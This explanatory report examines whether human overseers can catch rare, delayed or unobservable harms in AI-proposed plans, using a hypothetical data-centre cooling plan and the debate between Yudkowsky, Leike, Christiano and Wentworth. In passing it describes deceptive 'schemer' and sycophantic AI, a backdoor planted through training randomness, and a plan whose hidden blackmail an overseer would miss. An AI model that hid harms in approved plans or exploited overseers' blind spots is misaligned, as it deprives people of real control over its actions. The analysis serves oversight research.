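# Can human overseers judge plans whose consequences are rare, delayed or hard to foresee?

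## What does it mean for a person to judge an AI system's plan?

Human oversight of AI means that people inspect what an AI system does, or is about to do, and can stop it. Developers rely on it in training, where people's ratings shape what a system learns, and in deployment, where a person may have to click "approve" before the system deletes a file or sends a payment. In both cases, oversight works only as well as the person can tell a good proposal from a bad one. It is easier to assume a person can do this when the system proposes renaming a file than when it proposes a long, unfamiliar course of action, has more information than the person, and could cause damage that is rare, appears years later, or occurs where nobody is looking.

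A *plan* is a proposed action, sequence of actions or rule for acting that no one has carried out yet. It can be a single computer command, a five-year building programme or a rule such as "open the second valve whenever the water passes 20 degrees", which determines thousands of later actions. An *optimiser* is a system that searches many possible plans and proposes those that score best on some measure, such as cost, speed or a prediction of what a person will like. The *overseer* is the person or group whose approval or rating determines whether a plan goes ahead or earns a reward.

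The essay *Approval directed agents* combines these roles in a thought experiment. Arthur, an AI agent, estimates how highly Hugh, its overseer, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur therefore optimises for Hugh's opinion. The essay acknowledges that an ideal agent would sometimes act in ways whose good consequences Hugh could not have anticipated, as a strong chess player does, and that Arthur may miss such actions. Presumably Hugh would also fail to anticipate some bad consequences. If he would rate an action highly because he cannot see what is wrong with it, nothing in Arthur's procedure prevents Arthur from taking it.

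### A plan to cool a data centre

Google's data centres are a real and fairly benign example. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and DeepMind reported that it cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Data centre managers decided whether to implement each recommendation, according to *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018). Two years later the company stopped requiring their approval. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that acts directly. Every five minutes it takes readings from thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would change energy use, and selects those that use the least energy while meeting safety constraints.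 There are billions of possible actions, and the system discards those in which it has low confidence. A local controller checks the remaining actions against its own constraints, and operators can switch the system off at any time.

The operators themselves had prompted the change by telling the developers that vetting and carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system then pleasantly surprised them by learning to take advantage of winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which lowered the energy needed for cooling. An operator could explain afterwards why this worked.

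Now suppose a far more capable successor is asked to cut one site's cooling bill by a third over three years. It returns a plan with several hundred steps, which include changing the chemistry of the cooling water, letting parts of the building run warmer, reducing spare capacity, switching to a cheaper maintenance contractor and sending waste heat into a nearby river. The operator can confirm that the predicted server temperatures stay in range and that the arithmetic on the electricity bill is correct. She cannot work out how the plan will affect the pipes, the river or the contractor's other sites. If she approves it anyway, her approval is probably weak evidence that the plan is safe.

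### Before, after, or one out of several

Whether an overseer can judge an AI system's plan depends partly on what judging involves. She may approve or refuse the plan before it is carried out. This requires foresight, but a refusal prevents the harm altogether.

She may instead let the plan run for a quarter and rate the results. This takes much less foresight, but she can count only the harms that have appeared by then, and for this plan her verdict may come too late. How much the delay matters depends on what she can still undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's Claude models, classed only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions as apparently irreversible. But an AI model did the classifying, and it looked at actions one at a time; a series of individually reversible steps can still have an irreversible result.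 Ratings also serve as training signals, so an overseer who rewards good quarterly figures is training the system to produce them, whatever happens in later years.

An overseer may also ask for five plans and choose one. This is common in practice. When Anthropic examined why its coding agent, Claude Code, stops work and turns to the user, it attributed 35% of the stops to offering a choice between approaches and 11% to seeking approval or confirmation before acting. Choosing only requires the overseer to rank the plans, and the best one may still be unacceptable, for example if all five would overheat a river.

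*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness*, a partly fictionalised dialogue with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, takes this worry much further. Someone who asks an AI for 100 plans to cure cancer may expect about half to be reasonable. The dialogue argues that this is a mistake, because most possible plans fail and most of those that would succeed involve gathering power and resources in ways hostile to human values. The person choosing would have to read a great many plans and recognise the bad ones. A commenter objected that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess, where it clearly fails, so it needs some account of which tasks are hard enough to be dangerous. That seems a fair objection to the claim about power, but it doesn't affect the narrower point about choosing, because having more plans to choose from doesn't help an overseer who cannot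 recognise their flaws.

The plans that people judge in this way are getting longer. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that some of the rise may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to a news account of the report, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), which also put the agents' running time at 5.7 working days per researcher per calendar day. Nobody can read all of that work closely, and people review it unevenly. Anthropic's own figures, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), show that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for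 permission to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In August, Anthropic began sending the single actions to an automated check by default for individual and team subscribers. Amplifying, which publishes statistics on coding agents, looked at a small sample of 268 agent-written code changes that significant software projects had accepted and found no human reviewer for 54.5% of them.

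### Four ways to miss a harm

A *hidden harm* is a harmful consequence that the overseer does not detect when judging the plan. The cooling plan could have several, and the operator would miss them for different reasons.

Running the chillers near their limit leaves little spare capacity, so a pump failure during a record heatwave would take down the site. That combination might occur one year in five hundred, which makes the outage a *rare harm*. The operator knows that pumps fail and that summers vary, but neither her career nor a year's trial is likely to include the event, so she has almost no experience to judge it by.

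Suppose the new water chemistry is certain to corrode the pipes, but so slowly that leaks start in the sixth year, and the operator stops checking the plan's results after the third. The leaks are a *delayed harm*. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells a relevant analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, based on an interview or a work trial. Some applicants are "sycophants", who keep the child happy in the short run but harm the child's long-term interests. A work trial will expose them only if it lasts until the harm appears. For an extreme case, *Abstract approval-direction* considers what a person would have to do before they could carefully evaluate a whole future, perhaps billions of years of it.

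The operator could miss the harm to the river even if it were neither rare nor slow. The warm discharge could feed an algal bloom within weeks and force a town downstream to close its water intake. A river ecologist could give her a useful answer in an afternoon, but she doesn't think to ask, because her checklist covers only server temperature, electricity and uptime.

The contractor can offer the low price because he dumps old coolant at a site the operator has no right to enter. She may suspect this, but her suspicion does not help much, because no record or instrument available to her would show the harm, either before or after it happens.

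One way to distinguish these difficulties is by what the overseer would have needed to judge the plan correctly. For the heatwave, she needed many more trials or an analysis that could replace them. For the pipes, she needed to wait longer. She needed to ask one more question about the river, and for the coolant she needed access to what she couldn't observe. Actual cases will often combine these difficulties, and then fixing one of them may achieve nothing. For example, a slow underground leak where nobody has drilled a well is both delayed and unobservable.

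The remedy also depends heavily on what the system can predict, which is separate from what the overseer can detect. Here, a system *foresees* a harm if its own predictions include it. The cooling system's model might contain an accurate corrosion curve that is missing from the operator's summary because she asked for costs and temperatures. This can happen without deceit. Gamble and Gao's figures show that Google's system had more than 80 million training examples by July 2018, more than any operator has reviewed. Deceit would make the problem worse. Cotra's analogy includes deceitful applicants, whom she calls "schemers", who want the child's wealth and power. In both cases the information exists, and the task is to get it to the overseer. *Informed oversight* is oversight by someone who has access to all the relevant information the system has about its plan.

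But the corrosion might come from a reaction that no chemist has studied, in which case the model would predict sound pipes. The operator could then inspect every number in the system and still approve the plan. Transparency solves the first problem but not this one. In an intermediate case, the right calculation would show from the data that the pipes will corrode, but neither the system nor the operator has run it.

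### When approval is evidence

Approval tells us something about safety to the extent that the overseer approves harmful plans less often than safe ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of harm after approval = prior odds of harm × P(approve | harmful) / P(approve | safe)

The odds are the probability that a plan is harmful divided by the probability that it is safe, so a 1% risk is odds of 1 to 99. P(approve | harmful) is the share of harmful plans that the overseer approves, and P(approve | safe) is the share of safe plans they approve. When the harm is rare, "harmful" has to mean that the plan carries more risk than people have agreed to accept, whether or not the harm occurs, because an overseer can't know whether a heatwave will strike in eight years.

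Suppose an overseer reviews 100,000 plans, of which 1% are harmful. She approves 95% of the 99,000 safe plans and catches 90% of the 1,000 harmful ones. She therefore approves 94,050 safe plans and 100 harmful ones, so an approved plan has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, roughly a tenth of the risk before her review.

If the overseer cannot see the harm, she cannot treat the harmful plans differently, so she approves 95% of them too. Her 95,000 approvals then include 950 harmful plans. The chance that an approved plan is harmful is still 1%, though she may have worked just as hard and feel just as sure.

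Most real overseers probably fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose an overseer can recognize the harm in half of the harmful plans, and catches 90% of those, but cannot recognize it in the other half. She approves 50 of the first kind and 475 of the second, so the risk that an approved plan is harmful is about 0.56%. Anyone who tests her only on harms she can recognize will measure a 90% catch rate, put it into the formula and report a risk of 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of five.

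Rejecting more plans doesn't make up for failing to tell harmful plans from safe ones. If 1% of plans are harmful and an overseer catches 90% of those but also rejects half of the safe ones, the risk among the plans she approves is about 0.2%, twice what it would be if she approved every safe plan. So the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject is by itself weak evidence of good judgment, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste. Catch rates can also be far below 90%. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) stopped a planted dangerous command. Combined with the 97% approval rate for ordinary prompts, that catch rate would reduce a 1% risk only to about 0.9%. This estimate is rough, because the two figures come from different people in different settings, and Anthropic was making a case for its automated check.

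The formula also allows the ratio to exceed one. If harmful plans were on average more attractive than the rest, the overseer might approve 99% of them and 95% of the others, and her approval would then be slight evidence of danger. This would be odd if the plans were chosen at random, but it is a real possibility when an optimiser has selected them for their high scores. That selection can also change how many harmful plans reach her.

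## Is checking a plan easier than finding one?

An overseer only has to judge a plan, not invent it. People can often judge things they could not have made themselves, such as a meal or a phone. If the same is true of plans, a person could supervise an AI system much more capable than herself. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree sharply about whether it is. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some comes from using the word "checking" for two different tasks.

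### Why people might be unable to check

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives one of the most pessimistic answers in *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. He claims that no output of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, is both checkable by people and enough to make the world safe once they have checked it. He is discussing "pivotal" acts, which are strong enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

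Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already carry out such an act, an AI's plan for it must rely on something they don't know, at the very least that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. People then can't use their own knowledge to work out everything the sequence will do. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain, since nobody could guarantee that they had foreseen everything a plan would do even if it came from an equally clever human who was trying to fool them.

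The step from "nobody knew this" to "nobody can check it" needs more support. For example, nobody may know the two prime factors of an enormous number until a computer finds them, but then anyone with a computer can confirm the answer by multiplying them. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that multiplication is a special case, because an AGI's outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and only partly known to us. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment concepts, supplies much of that reply.

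Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains Vinge's principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who tried to write a story about a superhumanly intelligent person and found that he couldn't. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue. To build a program that played better than they did, its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to predict its moves, although they still knew that it would try to win.

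The entry then describes a second opponent, RandomBlue, which picks each move at random according to your own forecast of what Deep Blue would do. You would make the same forecast for both players' moves, yet you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue is bad news for you, because it has probably found something you missed. So an overseer can be fairly confident that a strong optimiser's plan will do well on its measure, even if she has little idea what the plan will contain. That confidence doesn't extend to effects outside the measure, so in the cooling example she can expect a lower electricity bill but can't infer from that what will happen to the river.

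Vinge's principle is about predicting a move before seeing it, whereas an overseer gets to see the plan. Many chess players who couldn't find a checkmate in four moves can follow it once someone shows them. So the principle alone doesn't show that people can't check plans.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes agents whose possible strategies people cannot hold in their minds. Such an agent need not be smarter than people overall, because it may just search where they have trouble looking. How often this happens depends on the domain. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich when extra computing power keeps producing better solutions, and adds that rich domains are more likely to have rules nobody knows. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because people can already play it perfectly.

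A chess game played in a real room can be won in ways that no chess manual covers. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists several, including bribing the opponent with candy, drugging them, switching the pieces while they look away and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. The entry proposes assuming at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are as simple as those of a machine that only reports what follows from the standard axioms of set theory.

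In the strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise a solution even if they saw it. *Strong uncontainability*, another encyclopedia-style entry, gives the example of someone from the 10th century trying to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even if they saw the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would not expect it to cool anything until someone told them how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. Yudkowsky uses nearly the same example.

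People who can't see why a plan would work are unlikely to see all the ways it could do damage. Even the people who design a machine can miss its harms. The engineers who first used chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators understood refrigeration well but didn't know the gases would damage the ozone layer.

It is unclear how far the strong form applies. *Strong uncontainability* supports it by noting that discoveries in human psychology have often been surprising, and by asking why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. But the entry also notes that some domains are well understood. Chemists, for example, can be confident that no agent will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The householder could also check the plan by having somebody teach her the physics, or by building the machine and feeling the air. The first option works only if she can trust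 the teacher, and the second only if the machine is safe to try. Yudkowsky expects neither condition to hold for a pivotal act by an AI that people don't already trust.

### Why people might manage it

Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) argues, by contrast, that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. Leike was then working on alignment at OpenAI, which planned to have AI systems do alignment research while people evaluated the results. That plan saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it.

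Some of his examples are mathematical. Most computer scientists believe that NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, differs from P, the class it can solve quickly. Other examples come from everyday life: spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers assess staff in much less time than the jobs themselves take.

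Leike's most quantitative example is NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet review committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Much of that agreement could be chance, because NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each chose a quarter at random would agree about 62% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong if their reviewers share a blind spot. Still, reviewers do seem to get some real information about a paper in about 1% of the time it took to write.

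Leike acknowledges that checking is not always easier. Writing your signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is yours, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some data is an encrypted dog picture. Two of his caveats matter more here. First, work built to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious system could plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it. Second, if an evaluator isn't allowed to run code because it might be dangerous, rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. An overseer who must approve an untrusted system's plan before anyone carries it out may face both difficulties at once.

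Leike's later statements keep the claim but limit its scope. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluation is easier for "a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he returned to encryption and signatures and said that the important question was whether the claim fails for tasks people are interested in. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described giving the evaluator AI assistants, an idea that also underlies proposals for debate and critique between AI systems.

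Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He calls the claim that people couldn't verify pivotal acts "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and says verification is much easier than generation in almost every area of research and development. He gives little argument for this in the essay, and two of his other disagreements seem at least as important.

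He rejects the idea that safety depends on any single pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. An overseer would then judge a long series of modest proposals and could learn from how the earlier ones turned out. He also doubts that AI systems will necessarily know many things that people don't. They might understand roughly what people understand, only somewhat better, or they might just think faster. Cases like the air conditioner would then be rarer.

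However, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that there is probably no reward signal, including one based on human judgement, that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to optimise as hard as possible. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so obvious failures may not force anyone to solve it in time.

### Easier is not the same as easy

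John Wentworth thinks Christiano is badly wrong about this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he claims that if he researched the objects in his house in depth, most would turn out to have flaws he hadn't noticed and would have paid to fix. For instance, a desk, chair and screen can hold someone's neck at a bad angle, but the neck hurts only later, and it takes some thought to work out why. Buyers don't know what to pay attention to, so manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI.

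One commenter replied that this attacks a different claim from Christiano's, which is that checking is easier than making. A bad refrigerator is a counterexample to that only if the buyer would find it easier to build a better one. Wentworth answered a similar objection by saying that a single property can be enough to block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't verify it. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it will build another AI. The alignment researcher he was debating argued that deception comes in many forms, and that people could catch some of the simpler ones and use what they learned to look for the rest, or stop producing such systems until they understood more.

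Leike and Christiano have decent evidence that checking something usually takes less work than making it. But an overseer needs a low chance of approving a harmful plan, and easier checking doesn't guarantee that. An overseer with only an afternoon will still miss things in a plan that would take her 10,000 hours to devise and 1,000 hours to check properly.

Wentworth and Christiano also argued about a real appliance, the portable air conditioner with a single hose. *Preregistration*, which Wentworth wrote before testing one, claims that these machines are so inefficient that buyers who understood the problem would choose a second hose. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the second hose helped much less than either man had predicted on the measure they had fixed in advance. Wentworth concluded that the measure had mostly failed to capture what he wanted to know. This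 is weak evidence about AI, but two careful people who had thought hard about a household machine still had trouble specifying what to check.

### One flaw is enough to refute a plan

The word "checking" covers two tasks with different logical forms:

the plan is unsafe = there is *some* serious harm that the plan leads to

the plan is safe = for *every* serious harm, the plan does not lead to it

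An overseer has to rule out every flaw to call a plan safe, but a critic can refute it by finding one. Suppose the cooling plan has 300 steps, and each has an independent 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that the operator would overlook. On average she would overlook three, and a critic would need to find only one of them. The chance that she overlooks none is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.

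Leike's comparison with NP fits the critic's task. If an overseer can quickly confirm a flaw once someone points it out, then the claim "this plan has a flaw" has a short, checkable proof when it is true. "This plan has no flaw" belongs to coNP, the class of statements that have a short disproof when they are false. Most computer scientists believe that some true statements in coNP have no short proof. Finding a plan that is both safe and effective can be harder still, because the search has to exclude flaws too. Christiano can therefore be right that checking a plan is easier than finding one, even when the overseer is unable to check it.

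Checking a plan is sometimes harder than finding one. Anyone can write a one-line computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell for every program whether it stops. Similarly, a person who writes her own plan can stay within what she understands, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever plan she is given. A good reviewer often sends back plans she can't follow, but this may mean rejecting the most useful ones, and she can still be misled by a plan that looks clear and isn't.

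Even in chess, where the rules are complete, checking a move can be much harder than checking a result. Anyone who knows the rules can confirm a checkmate. To confirm that a sacrifice on move 20 is sound, a player has to consider every reply, find an answer to each, consider every reply to those answers, and so on, and one overlooked reply can lose the game. Leike says that spectators can see who is ahead from the pieces and the position, though he concedes that judging a position can be difficult. A weak player who watches Deep Blue win has good evidence for its moves only after the game, too late for someone who had to approve them before they were played.

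Software is harder than chess, because a program can do almost anything. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide any non-trivial property of what an arbitrary program computes. In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato conclude that checking supplied statements about a program is easier than discovering true ones, which supports Leike and Christiano. But they also prove a version of Rice's theorem that covers verification, so checking has no general solution either.

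Testing can miss harmful behavior that is rarely triggered. Lecture slides from the University of Waterloo give the example of a program that runs one section of its code only when a hash of its input, a number computed by scrambling the input, equals 10. Testers will find it very hard to reach that section, so if it deletes a database, the tests may all pass. But once somebody supplies an input that triggers the deletion, anyone can confirm it by running the program on a spare machine.

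### Proofs that a machine can check

A warning in the same slides reads, "You can only verify what you have specified." People can specify more in mathematics than in any other field. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a small core program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Many theorems cover infinitely many cases, so a finite check can sometimes verify a claim that begins "for every." A reader can run that check without being able to follow the proof, let alone find it.

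In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level mathematics problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reported that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a model was generating the arguments for new results, while people helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

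Then, on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation that covered about 4,000 problems. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service, a pace that human referees can't come close to matching.

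*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results. Readers must rely on human review or trust in OpenAI for the rest, and OpenAI warned that results without a formal version could contain problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative put the share released without full verification at about 50%. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts over a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A tired referee can easily miss a wrong sign in a long argument, but Lean would reject the faulty step.

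Lean does not check that the theorem is the one people wanted. Leech and colleagues note that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 minus 5 is 0, so a carelessly written statement can turn out true just because of that convention. Someone who knows the field still has to read the statement and its definitions, but this is usually a far smaller job than refereeing the proof, and mathematicians mostly agree about what a conjecture means.

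### Why a plan for the world is different

Suppose the cooling system returned its three-year plan with a Lean proof that the servers will never exceed 27 degrees. The operator could trust every step of the proof and still be wrong to approve the plan. The theorem would be about a set of heat equations, and Lean can't check whether those equations describe her building. The theorem also wouldn't cover the river. She could add a limit on the water temperature downstream, but only if she thought of it, and the theorem would still leave out the contractor's coolant. To rule out every serious harm, she would need to write all of them down in formal notation, together with an accurate account of how they come about. Some researchers want to build formal models of the world for this purpose, at least for narrow tasks.

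Wentworth makes a similar point about shopping for a refrigerator. If an AI gave him a purported proof that one model would best serve his long-term values, he says he couldn't verify it, because he doesn't understand those values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are right. Another commenter added that complexity theory doesn't apply here, because it deals with tasks that someone has already defined, and that a faster computer wouldn't help, because nobody can write down the function that scores refrigerators.

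Plans that act on society are worse in both respects, since they affect more things that people care about and depend on how people respond. Suppose a health ministry considers a plan to shorten waiting lists by paying hospitals for each patient they treat. An official can check the budget, but she can't list everything that thousands of managers might do to collect the payments, such as turning away complicated cases or sending people home too early.

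Even refuting such a plan is harder than refuting a proof. If an economist warns that hospitals will avoid the sickest patients, no one can check by testing the plan on a copy of the country, and other economists may disagree. The plan's results may not settle the question either. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. It fails at launch, and the worker who made one connector can't tell, even in hindsight, whether he did his job properly. Similarly, the ministry could know five years later that deaths had risen, but not whether the payments were the cause.

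## Why does it matter that the plan was found by search?

People's own decisions have consequences they didn't foresee, and hardly anyone stops making decisions because of that. In an online discussion about overseeing AI systems, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, asked Paul Christiano why approving an AI's action should be any worse. An overseer who asks herself how much she would approve of the action if it had been her own idea would sometimes approve one that turned out badly, but wouldn't the same thing happen if she made all the decisions herself?

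Christiano said no, because someone who makes a sophisticated decision herself understands why it works. He allowed two exceptions. She might find a great action by luck, but then she might also be unlucky. Or she might run a really powerful search, which he conceded is "scary for the same reason".

The danger comes from the search, whoever runs it. An operator who turns up one thermostat by two degrees knows why that saves electricity. If she has a computer try ten million combinations of settings and uses the cheapest, she knows that it came out cheapest but not why. She is in roughly the same position when an AI system gives her a plan.

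Dai supported the point with an example that doesn't involve AI. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks tries many ways of protecting her network, and one of them happens to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack. She takes this for success and does more of the same. Christiano had already accepted that reasoning that "things like this have worked before" carries this risk, but he thought an overseer who refused to use it would give up too much useful performance.

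### A search with no mind behind it

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a search that involves no intelligence. The Outcome Pump is an imaginary device that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, can't enter the burning building where his mother is trapped. The device doesn't understand English, so he scans a photo of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he rules out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

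The owner thought his instruction was safe because it didn't occur to him that the building could be blown up. A human rescuer wouldn't have considered that either, but the pump's search doesn't leave out options that people would overlook.

The pump also has a Regret Button, which the owner can press if he dislikes what is happening, and the pump makes any future in which he presses it extremely unlikely. In the story, a burning beam kills him before he can reach the button. Similarly, a score that penalises an overseer's complaints gives equal credit to a plan that pleases her and a plan that leaves her unable to complain.

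One commenter objected that only very demanding wishes are dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that firefighters have a one in ten chance of getting the mother out within 20 minutes, and an explosion has a one in a million chance. If the pump only requires her to be outside by then, rescue is still 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. But if it requires her to be 100 metres away within five seconds, no firefighter can manage that, and the explosion is one of the few possibilities left. The objection seems right, and it means that how hard a system searches matters. An overseer has less to fear from a system that stops at the first adequate plan than from one that keeps searching for the highest-scoring plan.

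In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how complicated human values are, and that he wasn't claiming an AI would fail to understand them. A system could understand that the mother should survive and still select plans by her distance from the building.

The search can also produce plans that look harmless. In the comments on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness*, one reader imagined asking an AI for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The plan is to ask him how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster takes the question as a sign that the player knows about his affair, and he loses on purpose. An overseer reading the plan would see small talk and miss the implied blackmail that makes the plan score well.

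### The highest estimate is usually too high

Even without any hidden harm, the plan that looks best tends to turn out worse than expected. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied what happens when people estimate the value of several options, with some error, and choose the one with the highest estimate. In their simplest example, quoted in the encyclopedia-style entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect to get 0.85 less than estimated.

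None of the three estimates is biased. As Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, sets out, the expected error is zero for any option that someone fixes beforehand. The bias comes from letting the estimates decide. If B is the option that is truly best, then on average:

estimate of the chosen option ≥ estimate of B = true value of B ≥ true value of the chosen option

The first step holds because the chosen option has the highest estimate, and the last because nothing is truly better than B.

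The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about twice the standard deviation for 30 options, and for a million equally good ones it would be nearly five times. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but by less than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their *Correction* (2007) reports an error in the simulation behind their original figures. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

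Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayesian methods before comparing them. For example, if true values and errors vary equally, half of an estimate's distance above the average is probably error, so the chooser should halve that distance. This requires knowing how large the errors are. Arbital warns that a wide enough search will also find plans that the adjustment gets wrong, such as those whose estimates have larger errors than anyone assumed.

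On its own, though, the curse isn't very alarming for an overseer. It is a reason to expect the cooling plan to save less than the promised third of the bill, but not a reason to expect an algal bloom in the river. In the example with three worthless options, taking the top one does no more damage than taking either of the others.

### When hidden harm raises the score

The argument that search adds danger also requires that plans with hidden harm tend to score higher than plans without it. The *selection effect* is how much more or less often hidden harm occurs in plans chosen by score than in plans chosen at random. An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be.

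Suppose one plan in 1,000 carries a hidden harm. Ordinary plans have normally distributed scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmful plans' scores have the same spread but an average of 2, perhaps because the harmful step saves money. The optimiser proposes only plans that score above some threshold.

| Threshold | Plans searched to find one above it | Harmful share if harm raises the score | Harmful share if it doesn't |
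|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 43 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | about 660 | 10.5% | 0.1% |
| 4 | about 18,000 | 42% | 0.1% |

To get the 42%, take the chance that a harmful plan scores above 4, which is 2.3%, and multiply it by one in 1,000. An ordinary plan has only a 0.003% chance of scoring that high, but there are 999 times as many ordinary plans, so the two groups end up nearly the same size. Bayes' rule also gives the odds for a plan with an exact score of s:

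odds of harm at score s = (1/999) × e^(2s − 2)

Each extra point of score multiplies the odds that the plan is harmful by about 7.4. At a score of about 4.5, the plan is as likely to be harmful as not.

The overseer from the start of this report catches 90% of harmful plans and approves 95% of safe ones. If plans were picked at random, her approval would cut the risk of harm from 0.1% to about 0.01%. For plans that score above 4, the risk after her approval is about 7%. Her error rates are the same in both cases, but far more of the high-scoring plans are harmful. If she can't detect the harm at all, the risk for those plans stays at 42%.

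These results depend heavily on the assumed link between harm and score. If harmful plans scored only half a point higher than ordinary ones on average, their share above a score of 4 would be about 0.7%. If harm cost money and put their average two points below that of ordinary plans, only about one in 700,000 of the plans above 2 would be harmful, so a harder search would make the overseer safer. A search finds more hidden harm only if something causes hidden harm to come with a high score, and people who warn about search sometimes don't explain what that would be.

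Harm and high scores can be linked even if the averages don't show it. Suppose harmful plans have the same average score as ordinary ones but twice the spread, because cutting corners sometimes saves a lot of money and sometimes wastes a lot. Harmful plans again make up 42% of those scoring above 4. Someone who compared a few hundred ordinary proposals might find no correlation between harm and score, and wrongly conclude that a much longer search would be just as safe.

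### Where the link comes from

Some links are easy to see once someone points them out. The contractor in the cooling example charges less because he dumps the old coolant, so a search for low prices will tend to find contractors like him. If a pipe supplier unknowingly used a toxic coating that had no effect on price or performance, the search would be no more likely to pick that supplier than any other.

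Engineers chose chlorofluorocarbons for early refrigerators because they wanted a gas that wouldn't burn, poison anyone or react with much else. The same stability let these gases survive long enough to reach the ozone layer and damage it, so the property the engineers selected for helped cause the harm.

Goodhart's law is a more general statement of the problem. In its popular form, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, which have different consequences for an overseer.

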